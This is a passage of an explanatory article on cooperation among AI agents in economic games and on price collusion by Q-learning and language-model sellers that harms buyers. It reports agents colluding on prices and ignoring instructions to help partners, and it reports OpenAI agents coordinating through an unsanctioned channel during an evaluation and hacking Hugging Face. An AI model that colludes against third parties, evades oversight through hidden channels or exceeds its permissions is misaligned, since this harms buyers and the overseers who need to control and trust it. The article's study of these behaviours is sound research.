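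Private promises about votes were less reliable. In versions of the game with an elected manager who could reward and punish, some agents offered favours in exchange for votes. Agents carried out 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace. The researchers also credit managers with raising Grok's cooperation rate from 16 to 100 percent, but the groups with managers could send messages too, and messages alone had raised it to 95 percent.

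Messages sustained cooperation less reliably in mixed groups without a manager. Four copies of Claude kept one Qwen contributing for all 20 rounds, but in every group that included both Qwen and Grok, those two models' contributions fell towards zero.

### Why the results differ

The experiments appear to disagree about whether agents' words are worth anything, but they gave liars very different opportunities:

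| | Rounds | Who hears | What a liar risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shi and colleagues** | 1 | Everyone | Nothing |
| **Madmoun and Lahlou, Stag Hunt** | 3 | Everyone | Little, but it gains nothing by lying |
| **Madmoun and Lahlou, public goods** | 10 | Everyone | Fines from other players |
| **Lorè and colleagues** | 10 | The partner | The partner's defection |
| **Seyedin and colleagues, no manager** | 20 | One agent or all | Lower contributions from everyone |

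A model with the same dispositions could break its promise in the first experiment and keep it in the fourth. A lie carries no penalty in a single round, but a partner that meets the liar again can retaliate. The threat of retaliation deters lying when δ ≥ c/b, the same condition under which tit for tat deters any other defection.

Public promises can sustain cooperation between agents who won't meet again if the probability that A's next partner knows A broke a promise to B exceeds c/b, the same condition as for any reputation. If the promise was private, B can tell others that A broke it, but A can deny having made it. When a promise is public, the others already know about it and need to learn only what A did.

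This explanation fits the results, but only Seyedin and colleagues varied who receives a message while keeping the models and the game the same. No experiment here isolated the number of rounds or the penalty for lying in this way. Differences between models could explain part of the pattern, since Qwen3-30B did what it said it would in a one-shot public goods game, while Qwen Plus often did not over 20 rounds.

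## How well do language-model agents cooperate under different rules?

The experiments in the last section are hard to compare because they differed in their models and games as well as their rules. In their benchmark CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues kept the models and games the same and changed only the rules. Their six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that answered directly. The four games, all described earlier, were a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up 1 and the other player gets 2, the three-player public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and the trust game.

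### Four sets of rules

Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. Under reputation, the chance of another round was also 0.8, but each agent got new partners at random. In one version, the agent saw only its current partner's recent games. In a fuller version, it also saw the recent games of that partner's earlier partners, and of those players' partners.

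The other two sets of rules can work in a single round. A mediator is a program that moves on behalf of any player that delegates to it, following a public plan that depends only on how many players delegate. In the running example, with b = 3 and c = 1, a good mediator cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too and 0 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 either way, and if B cooperates without delegating, A gets 3 either way. Delegating is never worse for A than defecting, so A doesn't need to predict what B will do.

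A contract sets a payment between the players for each move, and takes effect only if everyone signs. Under the contract in the first section, for example, a defector pays the other agent 2.

The agents had to write the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, then voted for as many proposals as it liked. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random.

### What the theory guarantees

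Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four sets of rules can support cooperation in equilibrium. Mediators and contracts can do so in one round. Under repetition, if a defector gains g once and then loses l in every later round, defecting doesn't pay as long as

δ ≥ g/(g + l).

That is 1/4 for the Traveler's Dilemma, 1/2 for the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.625 for the trust game. The agents played at 0.8, above all of these.

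Reputation works only if agents are patient and have information about each other. The proof uses a norm like simple standing, under which A must know C's standing to judge whether B was right to defect on C. C's standing depends in turn on whom C met before, and so on back to the start, so the proof requires the fuller version of the record with no length limit.

The agents saw records of only three rounds. For records that short, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, that no agent gains by being the first to defect, but the others may not want to punish one that does. This reluctance matters more for reputation than for repetition, because an agent that punishes a cheat can damage its own record. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four sets of rules.

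### How much the agents gained

On the scale below, 0 is the average payoff if every player defected and 1 is the average payoff if every player cooperated. The figures for single games are published payoffs converted to this scale.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One round, no mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
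| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, partner's games only** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition worked nearly as well as contracts in the prisoner's dilemma and better in the trust game. It did much worse in the public goods game, where retaliating against a defector also hurts the other contributor. It also did badly in the Traveler's Dilemma, even though that game has only two players, so retaliation can't hurt a third. In these last two games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, so there was little cooperation to reciprocate.

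Contracts did best in the public goods game because they don't rely on retaliation. In that game, 94 percent of the contracts the models proposed made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. One sound proposal was often enough for the whole group, so not every agent had to be good at writing contracts. Mediation worked less well because GPT-4o and Qwen didn't consistently delegate, even to a mediator that would have benefited them.

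A high average can hide an unequal split. With contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had free-ridden, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Each combination of models ran only three times and both margins of error are wide, so a few lopsided contracts may explain the gap. Still, an agent that signs whatever the majority approves can clearly end up worse off. The experiment also enforced every contract automatically and at no charge, whereas a real market would have to arrange enforcement.

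### What selection adds, and what it assumes

The last column of the table shows what happens if owners keep switching to models that score better. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models. In each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grew or shrank according to how its payoff compared with the others' in the current population.

In the repeated public goods game, the models' scores initially ranged only from 1.14 points for GPT-4o to 1.20 for Gemini without reasoning, because they all often shared a group with free-riders. As the lowest scorers became rarer, the better reciprocators met each other more often and their lead grew. By the end, the average was 1.497 out of a possible 1.5. It rose because models that sustained cooperation with each other replaced the rest, not because any model learned to cooperate. In the one-round games, the same process removed GPT-4o,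 the most cooperative model, and payoffs fell.

The rise to 0.99 is encouraging because repetition needs no mediator or court. But the result assumes that owners notice which models do better, which the participants in Anthropic's market didn't. It also assumes that no new models enter, so the surviving cooperators never face an agent designed to exploit them. Finally, selection ran separately for each game, whereas an owner might use one model for everything.

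The calculation also assumes a very large population, and in a small one selection can work in the opposite direction. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total falls short of 120, with probability p everyone loses what they have kept. Whether or not the group reaches 120, a player that contributes less than another in the same group can expect to earn more, unless the group falls short and the loss is certain.

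When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to the others in its group. At p = 0.9, the models favoured by selection reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for models picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, selection at moderate and high risk instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its share. The switch happened at a population of only seven or eight agents. Both results depended on strong selection and on which models were available, so other markets may favour different models. Even so, owners who compare their agent only with its immediate rivals should tend to pick the one that contributes least.

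### Why reputation did so badly

Under reputation, agents defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had just defected. Punishing defection is reasonable if agents also reward cooperation, but these agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, the models other than Gemini defected in at least half of their opening moves. Most agents therefore soon had a defection on their record, and a few early defectors could lower cooperation across the whole group.

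The agents' written reasoning is consistent with this. They mentioned uncertainty about what others intended in 58 percent of their explanations, more than under any other rules, and never mentioned reciprocity.

Models can use a partner's reputation when someone else has already judged the partner. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, told models before a 20-round prisoner's dilemma that their partner was cooperative, competitive or unknown. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o all cooperated more with partners labelled cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents raw records and no norm for judging them, so each agent had to decide for itself whether a past defection was justified. In Zhu and colleagues' gossip tests, just agreeing on what a 0 or a 1 meant raised cooperation a great deal.

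Tewolde and colleagues also ran a Stag Hunt. With changing partners and visible records, the agents averaged at least about 4.9 out of 5 points. These models can therefore cooperate with changing partners when they have no temptation to defect.

It's safer to conclude that the extra information didn't help reputation than that it made it worse. Tewolde and colleagues think the models may have struggled with the extra history or with the way the prompt displayed it, which would fit the memory curse that Liu and colleagues found. But nearly two thirds of the gap between the two versions comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, across five combinations of history length and continuation probability, the fuller record did better in two and worse in three, one of them by a tiny amount.

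Not all models cooperate less when their partners change. The 2026 study *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compared people and models with fixed and shuffled partners. People's cooperation fell from 56.1 to 28.5 percent when partners changed. Gemma's fell only from 93 to 88 percent, Qwen always cooperated, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent. A model that cooperates at the same rate in both conditions may look robust only because it is not responding to the situation.

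### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recounts one of the first tests of language models in repeated games, in which Fontana and colleagues played three models against partners that defected at different rates. All three were at least as cooperative as a typical person, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tended to forgive partners that defected only occasionally. In a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different options, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round instead of taking turns, even though it could predict a partner's alternating moves when asked. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes had models play a donation game over successive generations and found that how well cooperation evolved depended on the model.

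Two studies suggested that models trained to reason were less generous than conventional ones. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public goods game in which agents could join an institution that punished free-riders. Reasoning models free-rode much more often than conventional models, which almost never did, and were less likely to join the institution. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared the two kinds of model in six games of cooperation and punishment and reached a similar conclusion.

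CoopEval mostly supports the explanation Zhu and colleagues gave for their gossip results, that reasoning models cooperate when it benefits them, over the view that reasoning makes models selfish. Its cleanest comparison is between Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Both versions almost always defected in a single round, but did well when the rules rewarded cooperation. Under repetition, the average score was 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without; under mediation, it was 0.87 with reasoning and 0.85 without. GPT-4o, which cooperated most in a single round, scored only 0.24 under mediation. In some cases it recognised the best move but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

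Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. Companies may now train even their direct-answer models on text produced by reasoning models, and switching reasoning off would not remove the effects of that training.

De Melo and colleagues' results also favour the second view. They compared the three older models with Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which can reason at length. In Harmony, where cooperating is always the best move, the newer models cooperated almost every time, unlike the older ones. Some of the newer models also defected systematically in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, when their partner could no longer retaliate, while others kept cooperating. However, the two generations differ in many ways besides reasoning, including size and training data.

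The 2025 public goods results are harder to explain this way, because the reasoning models also earned less than the conventional ones. Agents that follow their incentives can still earn less if they all free-ride, so an agent that is good at calculating its own best move may still do badly among agents with the same skill. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, where cooperation was worth sustaining, written reasoning lowered cooperation on average when the history was long. Reasoning seems to help models follow simple incentives more reliably than it helps them get out of a cycle of retaliation.

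### When helping is free

Neither interpretation predicts what a model should do when helping others has no effect on its own payoff. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this case with ten copies of a model over 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces of information held mostly by other agents. Sending information was free, and the sender kept its own copy. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

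A simple program that asked for what it needed, sent whatever others requested and submitted finished work completed 204 tasks. As a share of that, the models achieved:

| | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 46% | 71% | 76% |
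| **GPT-5-mini** | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The last two columns are meant to separate unwillingness from incompetence. When requests are automated, an agent mainly has to answer them, so a low score suggests that it is withholding information. When replies are automated, it only has to ask for the right information and submit its work.

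For o3, the diagnosis is convincing. It did almost perfectly when it couldn't withhold anything, and 39 percent of its private notes contained explicit plans to withhold or bargain. It described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading. The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. It answered 95 percent of requests in normal play, yet its output fell by two thirds when the system made the requests for it. If withholding had been its main problem, automating requests shouldn't have reduced its output so much. The large number of automatic requests probably changed how it behaved.

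Giving o3 a bonus worth a tenth of a completed task for each piece of information it sent nearly tripled its output. Without that incentive, it treated the other agents as competitors and ignored the instruction to help them.

The eight models show no clear relationship between capability and cooperation, although the study's title suggests that capability reduces cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, did best. The difference between o3 and o3-mini may therefore reflect how one company trained two models more than the effect of reasoning in general.

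### Newer models and mixed groups

Huynh and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They chose models that companies might deploy in large numbers, rather than the strongest available. In their game, the best outcome for the group depends on p. At p = 0.1, each player can expect to keep 36 of its 40 units if nobody contributes, but only 20 if everyone contributes an equal share of the target. Above p = 0.5, the group does best by reaching the target.

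The models mostly ignored this. When each played copies of itself, four of the five contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and the fifth, Grok 4.20, contributed far more than it needed to. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna usually answered correctly when the researchers asked which option paid better, but their answers had little effect on what they contributed. Extreme caution could explain contributing at low risk, but not why four of the models also contributed when p was 0, since there was no loss to prevent.

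These results count against the idea that newer models simply follow incentives. They don't settle the argument about reasoning, because two of the five models ran without it and Huynh and colleagues didn't compare versions of the same model.

Testing an agent only with copies of itself can also hide how fragile its cooperation is. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, and the Gemini copies contributed exactly what was required, so nothing covered the shortfall. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 coped better because they tended to contribute slightly more than they had to.

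### What "maximise your points" reveals

Tewolde and colleagues had a good reason for telling every agent to maximise its own points. If an agent also cares about its partner's points, its real payoffs differ from those in the table, and the game may not be a dilemma. But the instruction may have caused much of the defection in the one-round games.

Huynh and colleagues tested the effect of such an instruction. In one version of their game, they described the rules in neutral language and gave the players no goal. In another, they added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". When p was 0, so that contributing was pure waste, the average contributions out of 40 units were:

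| | No stated goal | Own payoff only |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The same model can look generous or selfish depending on a sentence in its prompt. But the sentence didn't make most of the models calculate carefully. At p = 0.1, Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units, while GPT-5.6 Luna reduced its contribution to 7.7. Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording and never told the agents to care about the group, so stating any clear goal might have had some of the same effect.

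An owner is unlikely to give a trading agent a table of payoffs. Someone who asks it to sell a bicycle for a good price hasn't said whether it should disclose a worn brake cable, so the agent will fall back on its habits. CoopEval's one-round results are a poor guide to those habits, but a better guide to what happens when owners tell their agents to pursue their own interests, which a market's designer can't prevent. It is useful for that designer to know that agents with selfish instructions still cooperated a good deal when they could sign contracts, delegate to a mediator or meet the same partner again.

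## When does cooperation among agents harm others?

Reciprocity can sustain cooperation that benefits the participants even if it harms outsiders. Suppose each act of cooperation in the donation game also reduces a third party's payoff by e. Tit for tat still deters defection when δ ≥ c/b, because e doesn't affect either player's payoff. With b = 3 and c = 1, each act gives the two players a combined gain of 2, so cooperation does more harm than good once e exceeds 2. The third party has no move in the game, so it can't refuse to cooperate as a partner facing extortion can.

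The best-studied case is sellers keeping prices high. Each could win customers by undercutting the others, yet all earn more if nobody does. Keeping prices high is therefore a form of cooperation among sellers, and it harms buyers by making them pay more.

### How two sellers learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers whose products each cost 1 to supply. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither seller gains by changing its own price. At the monopoly price, about 1.92, their joint profit is highest. Their demand formula implies these figures for every 100 potential customers:

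| | Both charge the competitive price | Both charge the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| **Each seller's profit** | 22.3 | 33.7 |
| **Customers who buy** | 94 | 73 |
| **Buyers' total gain** | 71.5 | 32.7 |

Moving from competitive prices to the monopoly price costs buyers 39 and raises the two sellers' combined profit by only 23. But a seller that undercuts the monopoly price can earn 41 instead of 34 for one period, so the sellers face a social dilemma. If a single cut brought back competitive prices forever, undercutting would be unprofitable if the discount factor δ were at least about 0.4.

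The sellers used Q-learning, like Russell and colleagues' agents. Each could choose from 15 prices and remembered what both had charged in the last period, so it had 225 situations to learn about. The sellers chose prices at random at first, and then experimented less and less. Training ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues set δ to 0.95 and ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

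In the main setting, the sellers captured 85 percent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. The share fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

To find out why nobody undercut, the researchers forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller then cut its own price to about 1.54, however large the first cut was. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

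No seller learned to punish forever, which Calvano and colleagues explain by noting that sellers still experimenting would soon have triggered permanent punishment by accident and become stuck at low prices. Memory and patience also mattered, as they do for other kinds of reciprocity. Sellers with no memory of past prices gained little, and impatient sellers (δ = 0.35) captured only 16 percent of the extra profit. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a learned pricing rule that punishes a deviation for one period and then returns to the high price, much like win-stay, lose-shift.

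### Could sellers learn this quickly enough?

Training took 850,000 periods on average in a typical setting. If sellers changed their prices every five minutes, that would be eight years.

Firms could train their software in simulation, but it would then meet rivals it hadn't trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new rivals, the sellers' share of the extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

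Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that a newer, faster-learning algorithm could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six months at the same pace. In 36 percent of simulations, the sellers had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, profitable cuts typically raised profit by only hundredths of a percent.

It's also unclear how many firms use such software. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing.

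### Are the sellers really punishing each other?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and found the same response to a forced cut, which was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. They then tested the trained sellers with learning switched off:

- When they forced a seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, its rival still cut its own price in 94 percent of pairs.
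- In 89 percent of pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point.
- The best possible plan against a trained rival, which could include repeated undercutting, raised a seller's profit by 17.5 percent on average.
- When they paired sellers with unfamiliar rivals, prices fell from 67 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13 percent.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat the second result as key, because a pair that always returns to the same prices would do so after any disturbance. But two players using win-stay, lose-shift also return to mutual cooperation from every outcome, and they still deter defection when b is more than 2c. The third result is more damaging, because if a seller could profit more from another plan, high prices aren't an equilibrium, and the sellers kept them only because they stopped experimenting before they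 found that plan. Five pairs trained with the original stopping rule had less to gain from a better plan, but it still raised profit by 10.4 percent.

Sellers can end up charging more than the competitive price without any reciprocity. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes earlier models in which this can happen even though sellers ignore their rivals' prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that some economists therefore call collusion genuine only if rewards and punishments sustain it, and spurious if sellers have merely failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Buyers overpay in both cases, but weakening punishment would work only against genuine collusion.

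### Language-model sellers

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let two GPT-4 agents set prices in a version of the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, plus notes it had written in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could not send each other messages.

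The researchers ran 21 games with a prompt telling agents not to undermine profitability and 21 with a prompt reminding them that a lower price usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both prompts. They averaged 1.69 under the second and were higher under the first, which led to nearly monopoly profits. When the researchers repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, prices averaged 1.79 and the sellers captured 43 percent of the extra profit.

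Fish and colleagues attribute the high prices partly to fear of a price war. When they replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its price rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but the fact that the two kinds of sentences moved the price in opposite directions suggests that their content mattered.

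The agents' actual retaliation was weak. Under the first prompt, when the rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's price in the next period was only about 0.01 lower. At that rate, undercutting the monopoly price for one period would gain a seller about 7 per 100 potential customers and later cost it about 3. A large cut might provoke a stronger response than the ordinary price changes behind this estimate. When the two sellers had different prompts, the one with the second prompt charged less and earned more. The agents therefore seem to have overestimated the retaliation they would face.

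Collusion may be harder to sustain in markets with more sellers or different kinds of agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language-model agents raised prices by 22 percent with two sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Prices stayed near the competitive level when language models faced Q-learners, which shows that mixing agents can delay collusion. The runs were too short to show that mixing prevents collusion, because they lasted only 1,000 periods and Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands to learn to collude.

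Agents can also collude without agreeing on a price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents selling several products divided the market between them.

### Harm beyond high prices

Cooperation between bidders can also harm a seller. Fish and colleagues ran auctions in which two language-model bidders valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid. Each bidder earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value, at the seller's expense, when the prompt stressed that lower winning bids bring higher profits, but only 0.6 percent when it stressed that higher bids win more often.

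In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned channel during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the channel. This shows that the agents cooperated, but not that they reciprocated, since they may have helped one another whether or not they had received help.

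### What could regulators and market designers do?

**Competition rules.** Calvano and colleagues note that antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements, and their sellers made none. Banning instructions to collude wouldn't help either, because Fish and colleagues' agents received no such instructions. If a merchant had asked GPT-4 whether it would collude, it would have answered no. Regulators could still hold the merchant responsible for knowing how its software sets prices. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

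But regulators would have to decide what counts as an offence. A rule against punishing price cuts would miss sellers that had never learned to undercut, and a rule against high prices could penalise firms whose prices are high for other reasons. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities obtain suspect algorithms and test them in a simulation of the industry, which they could never do with human managers.

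**Limits on communication.** Closing the private channels where agents can make side deals would remove one route to collusion. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models colluded by communicating. But the agents in Fish and colleagues' own experiment kept prices high when they could see only prices, so closing these channels isn't enough to prevent collusion.

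**Market design.** Market rules can encourage new sellers to enter, which disrupts established patterns. When a third seller entered and left Calvano and colleagues' market at random, the share of extra profit fell below 60 percent. Entry helps whether or not sellers punish each other, but its effect may fade as they adapt. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) instead proposes a mechanism that targets the enforcement that sustains high prices, so it should work best against genuine collusion.

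Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recommend testing pricing agents with unfamiliar rivals before deployment. These tests also need to measure the effect on buyers. On the scale we used for CoopEval, two sellers would score 1 if they charged the monopoly price and 0 if they charged the competitive price. But the total gain, including the buyers' gains from the table above, is 116 at the competitive price and 100 at the monopoly price.

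Reading agents' written reasoning can't replace these measurements. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared nine language models and found that the one whose explanations best matched how it set prices still charged more than the competitive price.

### Records that help honest traders can also help cartels

Agents that trade with strangers need lasting identities and records to avoid cheats. Sellers can use the same records to catch a rival that cuts its price. They could even apply an assessment rule such as simple standing, giving a good reputation to sellers that never undercut.

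Suppose sellers charge the monopoly price and respond to any price cut they notice by charging the competitive price for one period. A seller that cuts its price gains about 7 now but loses about 11 in the next period if the others notice. At δ = 0.95, this threat deters cuts only if sellers notice at least 68 percent of them. A public record of every sale price would let sellers notice nearly all cuts.

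A market could publish whether sellers disclosed flaws but keep their prices confidential. That would preserve the information that deters cheating while making price cuts harder to detect. However, when a rival undercuts the monopoly price, a seller can still see its own sales fall, from 36 to 22 per 100 potential customers in this market. An agent that watches only its own rewards, like the one Peysakhovich and Lerer built, could retaliate without seeing the rival's price. Hiding prices would therefore work best where sales fluctuate enough to disguise a cut. It would also make offers harder for buyers to compare, which could raise prices.

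Giving sellers new identities would make it harder for them to recognise one another but would also erase the records buyers need. A market could instead hide sellers' identities only from other sellers, as long as sellers couldn't pose as buyers to see them.
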